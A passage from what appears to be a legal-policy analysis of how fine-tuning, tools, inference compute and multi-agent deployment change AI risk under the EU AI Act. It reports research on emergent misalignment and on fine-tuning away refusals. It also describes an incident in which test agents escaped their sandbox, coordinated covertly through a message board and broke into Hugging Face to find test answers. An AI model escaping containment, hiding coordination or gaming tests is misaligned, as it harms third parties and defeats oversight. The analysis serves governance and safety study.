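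### Behaviour far from the training topic

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported this effect in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the answer did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also began to give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to hire a hitman, given to a user who had had enough of their husband.

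On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful or deceptive in ways its developers did not intend. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the newer GPT-4.1, once fine-tuned, gave them about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly hostile. A provider that tested only for refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

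Two other comparisons in the study matter for the security firm: the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent presented in the training data matters as well as the content of the answers. An assistant seems malicious if it secretly sabotages its user's code, but not if it supplies a flawed example for a lesson.

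The headline rate probably overstates the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards for interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models with 168 questions outside their training topics. The model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5%, and the one trained on sports 27.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3%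 to 46.2%.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best evidence that the effect is far from universal. They reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, using two random seeds. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one.

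Those two were among the largest models in the study, and size correlated with the strength of the effect across all 13 models (r = 0.67). This is worrying for a law aimed at the most advanced models, although a correlation across so few models is a weak basis for predicting the next one. Smaller models can also show the effect, especially when the training data are bad advice instead of code. Betley and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment in chat models with as few as half a billion parameters.

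Researchers disagree about whether a developer can avoid misalignment by stopping the training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could have stopped when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues had tracked a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and doubted that early stopping would work, because the model was still improving at the coding task after the misalignment began.

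The newer study covers more models and is probably the better guide to fine-tuning on insecure code. But its method requires a firm to run a broad test of misalignment on every saved copy of the model to know when to stop training, and a firm that expects nothing unusual from its training data has little reason to do so.

### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that a model uses some of the same internal features for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on insecure code strengthens those features, which then affect answers about marriage or medicine. Betley and colleagues cite work at OpenAI that found one such feature, a "toxic persona". Other researchers reported that models trained on different bad data develop nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their internal activity. If this explanation is right, a provider could monitor one signal regardless of what data a customer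 uses.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The direction for a model trained on bad medical advice closely resembled the one for risky financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but had almost no similarity (−0.04) to the one for insecure code. Suppressing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while suppressing the insecure-code direction instead increased them to 15.3%. A safeguard built for one kind of bad data might therefore worsen the misalignment caused by another.

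They propose a simpler account, in which misbehaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. To test it, they took 822 real user prompts and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. The distance was

1 − cos(prompt, average training prompt)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. In 12 combinations of model and data, the closer prompts drew worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

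The distances come from the original model, so a developer can calculate them before any fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

These results are promising but limited. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts, and they reported the network layer that gave the best result. Distance also failed to predict how answers changed when they added a few random tokens to the end of a question. Most importantly, their method ranks questions by risk only for training data already known to be harmful, so a security firm couldn't use it to find out whether its incident logs will cause trouble.

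Misalignment after fine-tuning depends on the format of the training data as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the answers could also change the outcome. A few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this improvement disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. In a synthetic setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the original model had learned well than from tasks that were difficult for it.

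Even a correct prediction of how often a model misbehaves would leave out how it misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the use of a single rate for this reason and measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. A security assistant that became slightly ruder could have the same rate of misbehaviour as one that began to conceal its mistakes, but only the second would be dangerous on a hospital's network.

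### Capabilities brought out and capabilities added

A fine-tuned model can score higher on a test of dangerous capability because it has stopped refusing, uses its existing knowledge better, or has learned something new. Comparing three versions of the model helps to distinguish these causes. If a version trained only to stop refusing scores much higher than the released model, the released model already had the capability. If a third version, also trained on the subject, scores higher still, the further gain is a mixture of better use of existing knowledge and new learning, and these two are much harder to separate.

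OpenAI used this approach in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to try to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

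Biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for that weakness. They attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, a tool that would have helped even without a change in the weights.

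Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance very little. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on harder, professional-level ones, where its score rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time and persisting with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such skills before release.

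The fine-tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3 on most tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after fine-tuning.

The study is good evidence that a provider can run such a test before release, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds little. Wallace and colleagues admit that their tools were fairly simple and their data limited. For instance, they had no examples of real attacks on previously unknown flaws. They also suggest that more pre-training on missing knowledge might achieve what reinforcement learning could not.

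The result is also specific to a model that was not very good at hacking. An attacker may not need to add hacking ability to a more capable model such as Astra, and losing its refusals is more serious because they restrict access to more dangerous capabilities.

Gains in ordinary skill are easier to demonstrate. In the Canadian experiments, accuracy on the training task rose for nearly every model and dataset, though larger models gained less because they had less to learn. But in *Lost in Refusal*, one instruction fine-tune lowered the model's score on its own task from 6.32 to 5.89, and unsafe answers still increased. When the researchers instead trained a model to summarise news, it became better at summarising, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean also rose by 4.5 points, so a customer can't assume that a fine-tune is safe because it improved the model's performance on the task.

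### What a provider can foresee

If product liability law is a guide, a competent provider should know what accessible research has shown. By that standard, the loss of refusals is foreseeable. Qi and colleagues documented it in 2023 after fine-tuning on both harmful and ordinary data, and later work has confirmed it on many newer models. A provider that justifies a release partly by the model's refusals should therefore assume that some fine-tuned versions will lack them.

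The provider cannot predict exactly how much a particular customer's training will weaken refusals, because the effect can depend on the random seed. It does not need to, because it can fine-tune its own model on a few common types of data before release and measure the range of results. This costs very little compared with pre-training. Research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning may eventually narrow that range.

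Emergent misalignment shows how foreseeability changes over time. Betley and colleagues say their first results surprised even researchers in the field, so it would be harsh to blame a provider for not expecting the effect in 2024. Since then, a provider has had good reason to expect that some narrow training will cause misbehaviour elsewhere, though it still has little idea which misbehaviour to expect or on which subject.

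This uncertainty may not excuse the provider. A court that followed the reasoning in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* might find it enough that the provider could foresee some kind of harmful behaviour outside the training topic. If the provider cannot predict which subjects will be affected, the reasonable response is probably to test the model with questions on many of them.

The provider is in the best position to check which capabilities fine-tuning could add, because it knows its model and has the strongest training methods. OpenAI did worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss, so a provider of an open-weight model can hardly claim that such testing is impractical. The provider is less able to anticipate new knowledge that a model gains from a customer's private data. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that the original developer is unlikely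 to be able to predict every modification, while the firm that makes one may know too little about the underlying model to recognise the risk.

How fine-tuning on the security firm's incident logs affects refusals depends largely on how the firm turns them into training examples. If each example pairs an alert with a label, such as "false alarm" or "stolen password", the data resemble the exam questions that mostly left refusals intact. If the examples are long, helpful answers to analysts' questions, they resemble Alpaca and Dolly, and the assistant will probably refuse less. This would matter most for requests about malware, because those refusals have weakened easily in the past and the assistant's users will ask about malware constantly.

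Emergent misalignment seems less likely if the examples show a defender explaining or stopping an attack, since this is closer to teaching about insecure code than to secretly sabotaging code. The risk would increase if the firm also trained the model to produce an intruder's next move without explanation, perhaps to test its clients' defences. Mixing in other material might help. In one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when insecure code made up at least three-quarters of the examples.

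Reading through the data would not catch every problem. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A firm that uses an AI model to write some of its training examples could, in principle, introduce a problem that no reader would notice.

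Training on hundreds of practice challenges barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, which is a reason to doubt that the logs will make the model better at it. The model might learn more from real logs, though, because they record what worked against actual companies, including methods that nobody has published. The provider can foresee that possibility without seeing the logs, but it can't estimate the size of the gain.

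A firm that fine-tunes a model could check whether its capabilities or safeguards have changed by giving the original and fine-tuned versions the same hacking tasks, harmful requests and unrelated questions, and comparing the answers. If the firm used the provider's own fine-tuning service, the provider could run the comparison too. If the firm downloaded the weights, the provider may never learn that the fine-tuned version exists, and the firm may have no suitable tests and no one who can interpret the results.

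## How tools, computing power and new uses change risk without retraining

A firm that ran this comparison would still miss much of the risk if it tested only the models on their own. The security assistant also controls firewalls and user accounts, and the same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on the systems around them. A test score depends on the tools, time and instructions that the testers gave the model, so it can go out of date even if the weights don't change.

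### Tools and surrounding software

A language model only produces text. To change a firewall rule, it has to work through other software, called a harness or scaffold, that reads the text, carries out the command and returns the result. A good harness also keeps notes, splits up long tasks and lets the model try again after an error.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much such additions help. The techniques they reviewed raised scores on different tests, so they converted each gain into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a better score once it has a tool. They estimated the compute C′ that a model without the tool would need to match that score, and defined the compute-equivalent gain as

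CEG = C′ / C

Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so on these tests, learning to use tools improved Toolformer as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

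| Technique | Tested on | Gain | Extra training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Question answering | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | Many benchmarks | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| LATS (an agent that can learn from its mistakes) | Programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
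| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

The extra training is expressed as a share of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain also applies only to the tasks tested, because a tool such as a calculator helps with some tasks and not others. Still, the measure shows how compute thresholds can miss increases in capability. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If a harness gave it a gain of 10 on hacking tasks, it would perform them as well as a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the harness needed no training, it would add nothing to the total that the Act counts, and the model would stay below the threshold.

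Developers now train step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the 2023 figures may not apply to current ones. But tools still make a large difference. In November 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9% without tools and 44.9% with tools such as web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The score rose to 51.0% when Moonshot ran eight attempts in parallel and combined them. Some of the improvement may come from finding answers online, which a user with a browser can also do.

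Surrounding software can also make a model safer. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while it works on hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs in the ChatGPT harness with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so it is unclear whether the harness or the prompt matters more. A customer that writes its own harness and prompt, as the security firm probably would, may get little of this protection.

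### More computing power per answer

Inference means running a trained model. A developer or user can put more compute into inference by letting the model reason for longer, work for more hours or attempt the same problem many times.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated cyber attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million required no extra skill from the person running the attack. It improved results by up to 59%, and the improvement had not levelled off.

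That budget is tiny compared with training. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses

2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

to process 100 million tokens, about one part in 500,000 of the Act's threshold. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the run would cost $500. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that a threshold based on training compute may miss capability gained this way, unless regulators stretch the words "cumulative compute used for training" quite far.

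Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it usually is in hacking. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A provider that tested the model once or twice would probably record a failure. But attempts are rarely independent, and repetition doesn't help with a problem the model can never solve.

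More computing power can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier and unauthorised strategies as they used more reasoning effort, and that they rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible. A provider that measures propensities with little computing power could therefore miss behaviour that appears only after hours of failed attempts.

### More users and more copies

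Rare failures matter more when a model runs more often. Suppose the provider tests the assistant 10,000 times and sees no harmful action. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 3 in 10,000. If four thousand client networks each run the assistant 250 times a day, that makes a million runs, and up to 300 harmful actions a day would be consistent with a perfect test record. The true number could well be zero. The test simply can't tell, and it would take about 3 million clean runs to bring the limit down to one a day.

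The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test, and that assumption can quickly fail when new people use the system. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. A later version, with a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, ordered live fish and was talked into giving away a PlayStation 5. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why a provider shouldn't rely on trials with its own staff. Someone will probably try similar persuasion on a security assistant to get an account unlocked.

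### Fewer human checks

The provider in the example may have justified its release partly on the grounds that customers would keep a person in charge of approvals. Suppose the assistant proposes 2,000 changes a day across a large client's network and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take about 67 hours a day, the work of more than eight full-time employees. The client will be tempted to let the assistant make routine changes alone, and then to widen the definition of "routine". This is easy to predict because the client bought the product to save labour.

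A person who only watches for alarms may also react too slowly. Since the July incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a long time for software that can change thousands of firewall rules in a minute, so the security firm would also need automatic limits, such as a cap on how many accounts the assistant can shut down at once.

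### Several agents together

A provider usually tests one copy of a model at a time, but customers increasingly run several together. Testing one copy alone would not show how copies behave when they can exchange messages and divide up a job. OpenAI found that in the July incident, some agents looked for software flaws while others searched for credentials or coordinated the work. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued things that might help the group, such as access and information.

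The agents also did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If the security assistant had the same weakness, an intruder who took over one copy might be able to misdirect the others. Copies could also cause trouble without exchanging any messages. If every copy requested the same emergency update at once when an attack began, the update server might fail for all of them, even though each copy had acted sensibly for its own client.

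OpenAI's findings come from a single incident involving agents with reduced safeguards, so they can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They do suggest that a good result for one agent is weak evidence of how twenty agents will behave.

### How the Code treats context

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on the provider of a *model*, but most of the changes described so far are to the *system* around it. In April 2026 Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Act covers AI agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026). A recital in the *Code of Practice* partly closes this gap. It covers reasonably foreseeable architecture, software and inference compute because they influence the model's effects, for example by making safeguards more or less effective.

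Appendix 1.3.3 turns this into a list of factors a signatory must consider when it identifies risks. They include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, how far the model can be scaled up, how the provider releases it, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. The list also includes inappropriate use, such as using a model for a task that doesn't match its capabilities. It covers every factor in this section, so a signatory can hardly claim that it didn't think of one of them. But it gives no thresholds and doesn't explain how to weigh the factors against each other.

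Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing by adjusting factors such as inference compute, scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, this testing must match both what relevant attackers could manage and the expected context of use. That context includes known uses of similar models and integrations the provider plans or is considering.

Security companies already connect AI models to their clients' networks, so the provider in the example should test with realistic network tools. Banning such use in its terms of service probably wouldn't excuse it, but an effective technical block might. Expected use is a poor guide to worst-case spending, because an ordinary client may spend a few dollars on an alert, while a criminal gang could easily spend $500 on the 100-million-token attack above. For hacking, the requirement to match attackers is therefore the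 more demanding of the two.

### The July 2026 incident

While OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) had expected the environment to be "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full capability.

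Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package software and used them to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left each other messages on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents collaborated, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). Jackson and Ford cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

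Most of the factors above were present. The agents had tools and reduced safeguards, and those chiefly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. By sharing discoveries, the agents pooled the computing power of separate test runs, which OpenAI says amplified their capabilities well beyond those of any single agent. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Others refused to take part. The test lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

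The incident reflects training as well as context, however. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating and that unauthorised communication had become more common during one training run. The 100-fold difference between harnesses is better evidence for the effect of context, because it comes from comparing settings rather than models.

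OpenAI could not have been expected to know about flaws that nobody had discovered, but the escape itself is much harder to call unforeseeable, because an internal team had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June and that on-call staff let the test continue. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired the package software, which incidentally wiped the message board. Testing then resumed, and the agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

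OpenAI's technical report, as Constantin quotes it, concedes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary, published the same day, says "should have". The difference could matter legally, because negligence depends on what a company should have done. Both versions add "with the benefit of hindsight", but someone with the authority to stop the test could have acted on the May observations at the time. OpenAI may have responded late partly because of how it classified the break-in. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood it mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

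In response, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October about loss of control and model monitoring, according to its page on the panel. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office's requests for information covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

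Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still be covered. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The case for applying the Act is stronger here because GPT-5.6 Sol took part as well as the internal research model. It would be harder to apply the Act to an incident caused entirely by an unreleased model.

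American lawmakers may be about to create a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, cites the incident as an example of AI evading human control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting requirement covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have required OpenAI to report this one. The draft predates the attack's disclosure by three days, which may explain the mismatch.

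### How far a provider must imagine unplanned uses

A provider can't test every setting. Just three levels each of tools, computing power, scale, oversight and contact with other agents would give 3^5 = 243 combinations. A provider can instead test the most dangerous plausible setting, with powerful tools, a lot of computing power and no safeguards, and assume that milder settings are safer. This works fairly well for capabilities, since a model that can't break into a network with every advantage is unlikely to manage it with fewer. The assumption is less reliable for propensities. The vending-machine agent behaved worse among strangers than among colleagues, and testing it with more computing power would not have revealed the difference. Providers also need to test propensities under realistic conditions, including ones in which people try to mislead the model.

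The provider also has to consider future prices, because a setting that is too expensive at release may soon be cheap. If the price of inference halved every six months, a $10,000 attack would cost $625 after two years. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended considering a "safety buffer", so that protective measures apply before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous. The Code's safety margin serves much the same purpose.

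As in *Hughes*, the provider can treat the kinds of change as known and the details as unknown. Adding a tool is a known kind of change, and a provider that has tested its model with control over one kind of network equipment has a reasonable basis for judging the risk of giving it control over another. The duty probably ends where neither precedent nor research suggests the danger, as the EU's judgments on antibiotics in animal feed imply.

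What counts as reasonably foreseeable changes as evidence accumulates. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that researchers had long worried about a loss of control like the one in July, and that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Before July, a provider might have called it far-fetched that security assistants in separate client networks would start passing messages through a shared update server, but it would struggle to say so now.

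## When a changed model must be assessed again, and by whom

New evidence like this can make a risk assessment out of date, and so can a change to the model. In the EU, who must then repeat the assessment depends mainly on who made the change. The original provider must reassess after any change that materially weakens its case for release, even if the change took almost no training. Another firm that makes the same change usually does not have to, unless it used a very large amount of computing power.

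### Changes by the original provider

The AI Act doesn't define the point at which a changed model becomes a new one. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) treats everything the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, before or after release, as further development of the same model. Under an earlier draft, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a provider whose changes used more than a third of the original training compute would have had a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final text keeps this threshold only for changes made by other firms.

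The final rule makes the duty to assess systemic risk continuous, so a provider can't avoid it by keeping each change small. But under the guidelines, the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 applies to the whole life of such a model. A company that keeps training a model from early 2025 could therefore make it far more capable and still have until August 2027 to comply, while a company that started a new pre-training run would have to comply on release.

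Providers must also keep counting compute after release, because further training could take a model past the threshold for systemic risk. Under the guidelines, providers should track the total throughout a model's life, although one might argue that later training doesn't count because Recital 111 mentions only training "prior to deployment".

The *Code of Practice* turns the continuous duty into events and deadlines. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more inference compute, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into their systems. Better evaluation methods can also be a ground, since they may reveal that the original tests were inadequate. A serious incident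 or near miss can be one too, even if it involved another company's similar model. On this wording, the Hugging Face break-in probably gave every signatory with a comparable model a reason to review its own report.

| Event | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately makes a material change and offers it on the market | Full assessment and updated report | Before the change goes on the market |
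| It discovers another reason to doubt its justification | Updated report | A reasonable time after the discovery |
| Six months pass, for one of its most capable models | Updated report | At least every six months |
| It approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |

A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send its report up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter interim report at once. The provider must still assess the model before releasing it.

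An updated report must contain the results of a full assessment and a log of what changed and why. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks, so a provider that wanted to release a material change every two weeks would need to have two rounds of testing under way at once or group its changes together.

Much depends on the word "materially", which the Code doesn't define. Suppose the original provider in the example doubles the time its model can spend on a task. If it had justified the release by arguing that the model can't get through a well-defended network, the change directly affects that argument. If it had relied on filters that block hacking requests, it could argue that the extra time makes no difference. A wide safety margin would also help it argue that the change is immaterial. It is reasonable to judge a single change this way, but a provider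 could make ten in a row and call each one immaterial.

The six-month rule limits this tactic. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last report. The Code omits the word "materially" here, so ten small changes should be enough to require an update. The provider can also skip it if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified. But the rule covers only a provider's most capable models, so a company that releases a new flagship every few months may never have to write a six-month update. Only the other grounds in Measure 7.6 apply to its older models, which may still have many users.

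### The lighter path for similarly safe models

A full assessment of every minor variant would waste testers' time, so Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider compare a model with a "safe reference model". The reference must have completed the full process with acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have its report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the reference. The provider must know the reference in detail and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers have this detailed knowledge of their own models.

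The model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from immaterial gains.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

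Benchmarks alone would not be enough. A copy of a model trained only to stop refusing might score the same as the original on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, but its provider knows that a safeguard is missing, so the copy shouldn't qualify. Emergent misalignment is a harder case, because a provider that hasn't looked for it doesn't know of any difference. But a provider that has fine-tuned its model on narrow data arguably has reasonable grounds to suspect it, because research on the effect is public.

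A qualifying model needs no independent outside evaluation, no six-month update and no published summary of its report. These exemptions are considerable, so it matters which model a new version is compared with. On the most natural reading of Appendix 2, a version that took this lighter path can't become the next reference, because it has not completed the full process. Otherwise, small gains could add up without a full assessment. If five successive versions each score two points more than the last on a hacking benchmark, each gain looks minor, but the fifth version is ten points above the original reference.

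As an exception, models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody assessed them to the Code's standard. This exception matters less over time, because a new flagship is unlikely to score as low as these older models. If a reference loses its status, for example because an incident reveals a danger the provider missed, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped.

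### When another firm changes the model

The AI Office would have to decide whether the change is legally the security firm's before asking whether the firm has become a provider. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines lists control over the weights as an important factor and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. An API lets customers use, and sometimes train, a model on the provider's servers. If the firm uploads its logs to such a service and the provider keeps the resulting weights, the fine-tuned version may count as the provider's own, and Measure 7.6 would apply to it.

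The provider could hardly run a 20-day assessment for each of several thousand customers. The Code's definition of "model" gives the provider some flexibility, because a risk assessment generally concerns the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, their variants with few or no safeguards, and the widely used versions.

If the firm downloads the weights and trains them itself, it is a downstream modifier. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if its modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indicative criterion, the Commission uses

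C(modification) > C(original) / 3

where C is training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25. Suppose this model has 70 billion parameters and a firm fine-tunes all of them on 10 million tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

which is some 2.4 million times less than the threshold. In an example in the guidelines' annex, an H100, a common AI chip, performs about 5 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. At that rate, one chip would finish the fine-tuning in under two and a half hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the costs are about $5 and $11 million.

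The security firm's fine-tune used 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 140 times as much, but still less than 1/5,000 of the threshold for its model.

The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so a modifier reaches the threshold by training on roughly a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or about 24 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model.

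If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. For the 3 × 10^25 model, this fallback is a third of the real threshold of 10^25, so a firm planning very heavy training has a reason to find out the true figure. The fallback can also be more lenient than the real threshold if the Commission has designated a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. For a designated model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the real threshold is 10^24, and the fallback is more than three times as high.

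A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties. Its documentation and copyright duties cover only what it changed and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out all the duties in Article 55. The guidelines don't limit those duties to the modification, and doing so would be hard because a modifier can't judge the danger of what it added without testing the whole model.

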